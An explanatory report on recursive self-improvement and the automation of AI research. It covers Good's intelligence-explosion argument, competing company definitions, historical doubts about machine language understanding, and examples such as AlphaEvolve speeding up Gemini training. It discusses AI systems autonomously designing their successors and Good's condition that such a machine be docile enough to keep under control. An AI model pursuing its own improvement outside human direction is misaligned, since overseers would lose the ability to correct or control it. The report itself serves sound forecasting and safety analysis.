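# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how likely, how soon, and how expert views have changed

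## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly in philosophy, futurism and science fiction. It is now a practical matter for a handful of companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the firms that develop them. The leading companies want AI to take over more of AI research and development (AI R&D), which covers all the work of making better AI systems, including ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and their analysis. People disagree about how far that will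 go, and about whether each generation of AI would then arrive sooner than the last.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. An early version (Good, 1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that with many times the money, engineers could probably match the level of a baby, and with a little more money, that of "the baby Newton and better". They could then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

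Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and supplied a definition. An ultraintelligent machine, Good wrote, is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument takes up two sentences in the original. Spelled out, it needs at least four premises:

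1. People can build a machine that surpasses the best human minds at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine surpasses human designers too.
3. A better designer produces a better machine, which is a better designer in its turn, and the gains stay large as the step repeats.
4. Nothing stops the machines, or the people in charge of them, from using this ability.

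Good stated the second premise and mostly took the others for granted. Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument in three steps in *The Singularity* (2010): AI will match human intelligence, it will soon exceed the most intelligent human, and soon after that it will exceed humans by as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also pointed out that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

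The third premise is the most open to doubt. Chalmers called a version of it the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This could easily be false. A machine 10% better than its human designers might design a successor only 1% better than itself, which might design one only 0.1% better again. If that pattern continued, every machine would improve on its maker, but the series would level off about 11% above the human starting point.

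People who quote Good's paper tend to leave out two of its points. Good wrote that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, but only if the machine proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also expected a long stage before it in which people and machines, working very closely together, would achieve the best intellectual feats. He was wrong to expect the machine before 2000, but his sketch of its design has aged better. He described a vast artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement and is taught much like a child.

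### How a laboratory builds a language model

Today's leading systems are language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. A neural network is, in practice, an enormous set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers run huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, through the network. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text that actually came next more likely in future. The resulting model can continue almost any document but follows instructions poorly, so the developers then train it on examples of good answers, some written by human experts.

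The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program checks whether each one succeeded, and training strengthens the patterns that led to success. This works best when checking is quick and reliable, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that must pass a test. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback and on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate.

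Finally, developers connect the model to tools. It can then open files, run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, repeating these steps until it finishes a task. Such a system is called an agent. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) describes an early example from Amazon, an agent that could take a codebase and general instructions for a new feature, read the relevant files, design a solution and make the edits.

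Staff at an AI laboratory do a lot of unglamorous work between one model and the next. AI advances mostly through experiments rather than theory, as RAND observed, and experiments need prototypes, data pipelines and constant repair. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes days of adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same chips. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, build simulated environments and assemble datasets.

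The same report acknowledges that there is little data on how this work divides up and no widely accepted picture of it. This makes it hard to say what percentage of AI R&D is automated, because there is no agreed total to measure against. It also leaves room for very different expectations. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. If he is right, a system that codes well is already most of the way to being an AI researcher, but it is further away if research is limited mainly by scientists' judgement about what to try.

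### Four things under one name

In its mildest sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps human researchers, which is already happening. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A person still decides whether the environments are worth having.

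A much stronger sense of the term is full automation of AI R&D, where AI systems can do all of the work without human researchers. Full automation does not by itself make research fast. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in a passage that Cunningham reproduces, separates three milestones for any sector. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep up some output without people, "painstakingly limping along", so a laboratory that removed its researchers at this stage would be fully automated but slower than before. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity.

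Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the speed-up itself. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI doing research work. A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models at about double an earlier rate, sceptics answered that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster.

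An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI systems, and these enlarge the workforce again.

AI can help to build better AI without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to get from one model to the next, with six spent writing code and six spent waiting for experiments and training runs. A model that doubles the speed of coding cuts the cycle to nine months. If the next model doubles it again, the cycle falls to seven and a half months, and a third doubling cuts it to six and three-quarters. Each model has sped up work on the next, but further doublings can't bring the cycle below six months. If each new model remains the same size of step, progress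 therefore never gets more than twice as fast.

There are plenty of real cases in history. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, lists some in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. He calls this weak recursion and thinks it is normal in technology. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened, and he sees almost no evidence of it in what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

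The comparison is fair for now, though the smith still made every decision himself. Chan and colleagues say AI may differ because, as it replaces people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. The six months of waiting in the example above would then shrink too, perhaps because AI had found experiments that need fewer chips or training methods that take less time. Even full automation would not guarantee that the wait would shrink enough for self-improvement to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam doubts, based on current data, that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

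### The software loop and the hardware loop

AI can contribute to its own development by improving software or hardware. Software here covers algorithms, code, training data and the way research is organised. Hardware covers the chips that run all of this and the number available.

The hardware and software loops run at very different speeds. A better chip has to be manufactured and installed in a data centre, so a hardware gain typically takes years to reach the researchers. A software gain, such as faster code or a better set of training tasks, may be in use within days or weeks. Some software gains take longer because a full training run can last three months or more, but developers can also keep improving an existing model by further training after the main run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop its generation time. He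 argues that modellers have neglected it, and that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date, even in theory, unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Earlier writers often had the hardware loop in mind. Chalmers retells an argument from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, condensed into a few lines in 1996. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI systems take over processor design. After two years these systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would have exceeded any finite limit. Chalmers noted that physics forbids this. A more ordinary problem is that the calculation assumes chip factories speed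 up along with the designers.

This is why the recent debate focuses on the software loop, with the stock of chips held fixed. Some critics consider this separation artificial. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This goes too far as an objection to all recursive self-improvement, since better software on the same chips is still an improvement. It is a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion, because software research needs chips for its experiments.

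### Competing definitions

Companies disagree on what the term means. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to AI that improves models fully autonomously, as Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and wrote that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, by contrast, wrote of "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", as quoted in the article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Much of the gap between these statements comes from different definitions rather than different views of the state of the technology. Clark himself used both senses that same month. Cunningham quotes him contrasting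 a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, with a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity.

OpenAI has also loosened its wording over time. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, described a runaway loop in which a model's improvements make it capable of more improvements. The 2025 version, according to R&D World's *OpenAI framework* (2025), tied "recursively self improving" AI to a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D". By 2026 the company was finding early signs of recursive self-improvement in systems already in use, and using "full RSI" for its most extreme form. A warning from 2023 and an announcement from 2026 may therefore describe different things.

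Definitions vary just as widely outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* applies the term only when a system improves its own architecture, training process or code, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Ord deliberately includes everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the loop's gains explode or quickly fizzle out.

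Several groups have tried to replace the single word with a classification. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, define it broadly as AI systems contributing to their own improvement, then classify the relevant activities. A single word would hide the differences they found between these activities. Multiple leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, yet no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, name four ways AI systems now help improve themselves: they revise their outputs, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they generate, and increasingly conduct AI research. A Chinese team, in a preprint covered by Live Science, proposes a five-level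 scale instead. Humans lead at the lowest level. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and choose how to fix them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves.

In this report, recursive self-improvement broadly means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. This covers both an agent that fixes a researcher's bug and a laboratory with no human researchers left, so each claim comes with the degree of human involvement it assumes. Full automation of AI R&D, AI-attributable acceleration and intelligence explosion are stricter ideas, and this report refers to them by those names.

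## Why was language expected to be so hard for machines?

Companies hope to automate AI research with language models. For decades, many researchers and philosophers would have thought this plan backwards. They believed that understanding ordinary language required most of what makes a person intelligent, so they expected machines to manage it late, perhaps last. Their arguments were serious, and parts of them still hold.

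### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and mathematician, was one of the first people to work on machine translation, but by the end of the 1950s he thought the field's goal was unattainable. He made his case in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) with a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box. He finds it. The box was in the pen. John is very happy.

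In "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers who know the box is a toy box choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. Grammar can't settle the meaning, because both readings are grammatical. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because there "pen" means the enclosure.

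Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to launch machine translation. Weaver suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also draw on their own knowledge. When colleagues asked why a machine couldn't have that knowledge too, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would fall short, because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to do so.

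Masterman (1959) discussed the same sentence and argued that "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation was feasible, but the pessimistic view prevailed. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique, and in 1966 a US government report concluded that there was no predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

Bar-Hillel was right that a reader needs knowledge and inference to understand his sentence, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules of inference themselves. A neural network acquires a great deal of this knowledge in pre-training, as a by-product of predicting text. Weaver's idea also looks better now than it did in 1960. A language model does use the surrounding words to work out what "pen" means, but it can do so only because of what it has already learned from other texts.

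### Background knowledge and "AI-complete" problems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought machines lacked more than facts. His report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), named three human abilities that he believed computer programs necessarily left out. People are dimly aware of things they aren't attending to, they can separate what is essential from what is incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. The New York Review of Books explained the last ability by pointing out that in one context people disregard a meaning of a word that would occur to them at once in another.

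This background is hard to write down. Besides facts about boxes and pens, the program needs rules for when each fact matters, and those rules have exceptions that need further rules. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

Language models are evidence against his view in one way, since they run on ordinary digital computers. But engineers built them by training networks loosely inspired by the brain, rather than by the approach he attacked, which was writing out the rules.

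By the 1980s researchers were calling problems of this kind "AI-complete", a play on "NP-complete" in computer science. A fast method for solving any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class, because mathematicians have shown how to convert the others into it. Similarly, calling language understanding AI-complete implies that a machine that fully solved it would also have solved general intelligence.

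The comparison makes the idea sound more rigorous than it is. Nobody has proved such a conversion for language, so "AI-complete" is an informal judgement, and it concerns complete mastery. Even if perfect understanding required general intelligence, a machine with much less might still be very useful for translating, summarising and writing code.

### A test of common sense

Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned examples like Bar-Hillel's into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them had helped create the test, and Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance.

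The best-known example is a sentence about a trophy that won't go into a suitcase "because it is too large". The program has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Only that one word has changed, so a reader must know that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or when its container is too small.

A program that always picks the most recent noun gets one version of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also excluded sentences that word association could solve, such as one asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together. People should score close to 100%.

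When the organisers ran the challenge in 2016, no system did much better than chance. The first clear improvement came in 2018, with a score of 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A system by Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by that November the best score was 90.1%. The winning method was to further train a language model, already trained on a large body of text, on similar puzzles.

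In a 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would beat the test without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to do so too. A model trained specifically on pronoun puzzles may be unable to apply what it learned about trophies and suitcases to any other task.

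That verdict was fair for the systems of 2019 but is harder to defend for their successors. Kocijan and colleagues suggested tougher tests, including free-form questions about a long document and new tasks set by verbal instructions. People now routinely give language models both kinds of task. The models still make mistakes, but a system that can handle such varied requests is no longer exploiting the quirks of one small set of puzzles.

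### Hofstadter on translation

In 2016 Google rebuilt its translation service around neural networks, as Lewis-Kraus (2016) described in *The Great A.I. Awakening*. Two years later, Hofstadter tested the service for an essay in The Atlantic, which *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes at length. He gave it a remark about a couple who have two of everything, such as his car and her car, and his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. A translator who saw the point would have marked the owners, perhaps with "sa voiture à elle" for her car.

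Hofstadter said that he translates by way of images, memories and scenes, and only then looks for words. He did not think machines were barred from doing this in principle. But he believed they would translate jokes and novels well only once they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", and he judged that to be "extremely far away". (He has since changed his mind about how far away such machines are.)

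The essay showed that one program missed the point of one sentence, but not that every successful translator must work as Hofstadter does. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) responds with the familiar comparison to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

### Can anyone learn meaning from text alone?

Hofstadter had also complained that the program "doesn't even know that words stand for things", as quoted in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*. Bender and Koller (2020) developed a similar idea into a theoretical argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. If the argument is sound, no amount of text will teach a machine what words mean.

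Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn how the two are connected, because its training data contains many instances of *e* but no instances of *i*.

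They illustrate this with a very clever octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts B off and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in similar exchanges. A accepts the reply, but she supplies its meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

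Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. But a few weeks before the paper appeared at a conference, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

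One bad example doesn't refute the general argument, but the argument has a weak step. Bender and Koller say that to keep up the pretence without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But what people write depends on what the world is like, so a learner that gets good enough at predicting their messages may instead form some internal model of ropes, coconuts and bears, because the model improves its predictions. Bender and Koller accept that networks capture some "reflection" of meaning, but deny that this is enough.

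In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads huge quantities of Java code but never sees any of it run. They say it can't learn what the programs do, because nothing in the data connects code to results. Colleagues pointed out that public code often includes tests that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret those tests could conceivably learn meaning from them. Modern reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding code that gives correct results. Their argument therefore does not apply in its original form to coding agents, and hopes for automated AI research rest mainly on coding.

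### The case for prediction

Other early thinkers were more hopeful. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the person. The judge may ask about anything, as *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* explains. Turing chose conversation because it can touch on every subject a person knows about, which is much the same reason others thought it hard. Yet he expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute exchange, a much lower bar than the full test. *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) includes the argument that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' remarks back on them, had arguably cleared that bar already.

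Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, contributed an idea that turned out to matter more: measuring what people know about a language by how well they predict its text. In experiments published in 1951, he asked people to guess a passage of English one letter at a time. They guessed so well that he estimated English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, given a hundred letters of context. If each character were equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or a space, whatever came before it, the figure would be about 4.75 bits. The difference measures how much a reader already knows about what is coming.

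Predicting text and compressing it are essentially the same task. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record that word. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too…" and suppose that only "small" and "large" are possible. A predictor with no information about containers gives each word a probability of one half, so recording "small" takes one bit. It takes only about 0.07 bits if the predictor uses information about how suitcases work to give "small" a probability of 95%. This connection between prediction and compression led Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, to offer prize money in 2006 for compressing an extract of Wikipedia.

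People who hold this view agree with Bar-Hillel that understanding language requires knowledge of the world. They think a network rewarded for better predictions will eventually acquire that knowledge, because it improves predictions. This may take a long time, because most of the early gains come from spelling, grammar and common phrases, while knowing the size of a suitcase helps predict very few words. This may be why GPT-2 could produce fluent paragraphs and still fail at three plus five. Researchers could not use this argument to predict how much data or computing power a network would need to learn a particular fact. They had to find out by building larger models.

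### Self-improvement without language

If full command of language required general intelligence, it could not serve as a stepping stone to self-improvement, because a machine able to read a research paper, question its author and write up a new result would already match a person. A less capable machine would have to improve itself by working with something other than language. Computer code and mathematics were the obvious candidates, since neither has the kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel described.

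Eliezer Yudkowsky developed one version around 2000. He used "seed AI" for a program designed to understand, modify and improve itself, starting from well below human ability. People would write the initial program, which would then take over more and more of its own redesign. He stressed the advantages a machine might have in this work, and suggested giving it something like a sense for code, as people have sight.

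Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is more exact. It is a design for a program that contains a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal. Part of the program searches for a mathematical proof that a particular rewrite of the code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the program makes the change. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, and needs no human researchers once it is running.

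Yudkowsky's case rested on the benefits of working directly on code, and Schmidhuber's construction does not require language, so neither proposal depends on machines mastering language last. Good had imagined a machine taught much like a child, which is hard to do without talking to it. The two later designs are compatible with language coming late, but not all the early writers on self-improvement expected this.

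The formal route has its own difficulty, because improvements are often hard to prove. Researchers can sometimes prove that a program will run faster, but they can almost never prove that a change to a neural network will make it better at chemistry or translation, so they train the network and test it. A Gödel machine with realistic axioms could spend a very long time looking for a proof of something that an engineer could settle by experiment in an afternoon.

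### What the forecasters expected

By 2016, machine-learning researchers were less pessimistic about language than Bar-Hillel or Dreyfus had been. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049.

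The date forecast for translation looks roughly right, though that depends on the languages and the kind of text. The date for essays was too late. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks schools were worrying that pupils would use it to write their homework. The date forecast for a bestseller is still more than two decades away.

The same survey asked when machines could take over whole jobs, including that of an AI researcher. For that job, the median answer was 80 years among respondents with a first degree from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America, or between 2096 and 2140. These experts expected machines to write a decent essay within ten years and to do AI research about a century later. Some of that gap comes from the wording, because Grace and colleagues got much later dates when they asked about occupations than when they asked about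 tasks. But wording can't explain all of it, since the same respondents expected machines to take over truck driving in only 10 to 13 years. Most of them evidently did not see skill with language as a sign that automated research was near.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had forecasters predict the best scores that AI would achieve by mid-2022 on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, they expected 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. But progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering was slower than they expected.

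Specialists in language were doubtful too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 active researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and Americans and probably Twitter users were over-represented. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest such error in the survey. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as those linguists use to describe syntax, would be necessary for at least some important problems.

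The leading language models have so far done without such hand-built structure, and much of the field underrated how far general methods would go. The 17% were not necessarily right, though, because the statement they endorsed was extreme, and developers have since added new kinds of reinforcement learning and tool use to scale.

### Performance and understanding

The old claim that language tasks draw on a vast store of knowledge has held up well. But researchers also expected that nobody could get this knowledge into a machine without first solving general intelligence, and that was wrong unless today's language models already count as generally intelligent. Researchers still disagree about whether the models understand what they read.

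The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests that models passed for the wrong reasons. In 2018 the best systems scored no more than 69 out of 100 on GLUE, a set of nine reading tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*. Within about a year, machines had passed the human score. But Bender and Koller describe two experiments on Google's BERT, one of the models behind that rise. When researchers altered an argument test so that certain words no longer gave away the answers, BERT's performance fell to chance. On another test, designed so that simple rules about overlapping words would fail, it did significantly worse than chance. This strong evidence about BERT is only weak evidence about much larger models trained in other ways.

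Researchers also disagree about what would count as understanding. In a survey, Michael and colleagues asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had images or other kinds of data. They deliberately left "understand" undefined, so part of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

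For recursive self-improvement, performance matters more than understanding. If an agent finds a change that makes training 10% cheaper, the laboratory can put the savings into the next model whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. Good's argument also depends on performance, because a machine counts as a better designer if it designs better machines.

Understanding would matter if a system without it failed at research. The octopus failed when A invented something new, and AI research consists largely of trying new things. If language models can handle only what resembles their training text, they will speed up routine coding but be much less useful beyond it. Experiments can test this claim about performance without anyone settling what "understand" means. Tests of code are easier to trust than tests of research proposals, because a program that crashes has clearly failed,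 while a fluent proposal needs a human judge, who may read sense into it as A did with the octopus's replies.

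## Why would skill with language bring self-improvement closer?

AI researchers spend most of their working day reading papers, discussing plans, writing programs, studying logs and arguing about results. They do this work in ordinary language or code, so a system that handles text well can attempt almost any part of their job, which isn't true of a nurse's job or a plumber's. The claim that AI systems will automate AI research early starts from this observation.

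### The argument

The full argument has five premises:

1. Researchers do most AI research in text and code.
2. Language models learn from an enormous record of both, including papers, textbooks, public programs and discussions of what went wrong with them.
3. Computers can check much of the work by running it. Developers can use these checks to train a model, and later to filter out its mistakes.
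4. The work needs no robots or laboratory benches, so a system with the right skills can do it on computers that already exist.
5. AI companies have a great deal to gain from automating this work, and they know it better than any other kind of work.

If these are true, AI systems may well take over AI R&D before most other work. Chan and colleagues made most of this case in 2026, calling AI R&D "a primarily digital domain with many clear measures of success". They added that automating it would bring a major competitive edge and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows.

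*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. A scientist at a leading company put the argument more bluntly, saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning). Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, from help with programming to autonomous research. They are not a fair sample of the field, though. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement.

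In Yudkowsky's older argument, a seed AI would also improve itself by working on code, but it would not need to master human language first. In the newer argument, a model learns to code, and learns much else about research, by predicting text.

The third premise does more to set AI research apart than the first and fourth, which also apply to lawyers and translators because they too work with text on computers. A researcher can run a training script and see whether the model got better, whereas a lawyer has no similar way to test whether a contract will hold up in court.

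### One small project, task by task

Suppose a researcher suspects that repeated documents in the training data make a language model worse. Websites often copy each other, so a model may see the same press release hundreds of times. She decides to train two small models, one on the raw data and one on the same data without the near-copies, and compare how well they predict text neither has seen.

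| Task | Text or code involved | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Papers and notes on earlier experiments | Whether a cited paper exists and contains the quoted figure | Which results to believe |
| Hypothesis | One sentence about near-copies | Very little | Whether the question deserves a week's work |
| Code | A filter and a training script | Whether the code runs and the filter catches planted copies | Whether the code tests the right thing |
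| Runs | Commands and logs | Whether both runs finish with the same settings | Whether an odd-looking curve is a reason to stop |
| Analysis | Numbers and a few paragraphs | Whether the difference persists when she repeats the runs | Whether something else explains it |
| Write-up | A short report | Whether its numbers match the logs | Whether it claims too much |
| Next step | A plan | Nothing, until someone tries it | Whether to scale up, change course or drop the idea |

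Every task involves text or code, consistent with the first premise. Many automatic checks are available in the middle of the project, but few are available at the start, when the researcher decides what to study, or at the end, when the researcher decides what to do with the answer.

Even in the middle, the checks miss problems. Removing near-copies also makes the dataset smaller. If both models train for the same number of steps, the one given the smaller dataset trains on each page more often, which could explain the difference in scores. A program that compares the two scores won't reveal this unless someone has thought to test for it.

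The checks also differ in how much time and computing power they take. It takes seconds to find out that a script crashes, but the researcher needs two training runs to test her hypothesis, and a much larger run to learn whether the result holds for a leading model.

### What language adds to code

Researchers usually give loose instructions, such as "find out whether the duplicates are hurting us". A language model can turn this into a specific experiment, or ask what counts as a duplicate. A system that could only write code would need someone to specify each program precisely.

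A language model can also use results that exist only as prose. If another group has published a good method for finding near-copies, the model can read the description and write the filter. It can criticise the draft analysis too, for example by pointing out that the second dataset was smaller.

Finally, language lets agents divide work. One agent can ask another to write the filter and a third to look for documents that slip past it, using the same kind of instructions people give each other. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems.

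Language skills matter because programming is only part of AI development. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, also count choosing problems, designing benchmarks and writing up results among its main activities, and these involve a lot of discussion.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a working example of a language model improving code used in AI development. A person gives it instructions, a starting program that works but needn't be good, and an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then gives Google's Gemini models some of the better programs found so far, and the models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the best ones in a database, which it uses for examples in the next round.

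One of the targets of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system was a kernel, a low-level routine that runs over and over during training, which multiplies large grids of numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up the multiplication, which sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of the kind of model it depends on.

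The gain is real but small, since 1% of a three-month training run is about a day. The two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The saving in labour may matter more, since Google DeepMind says this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

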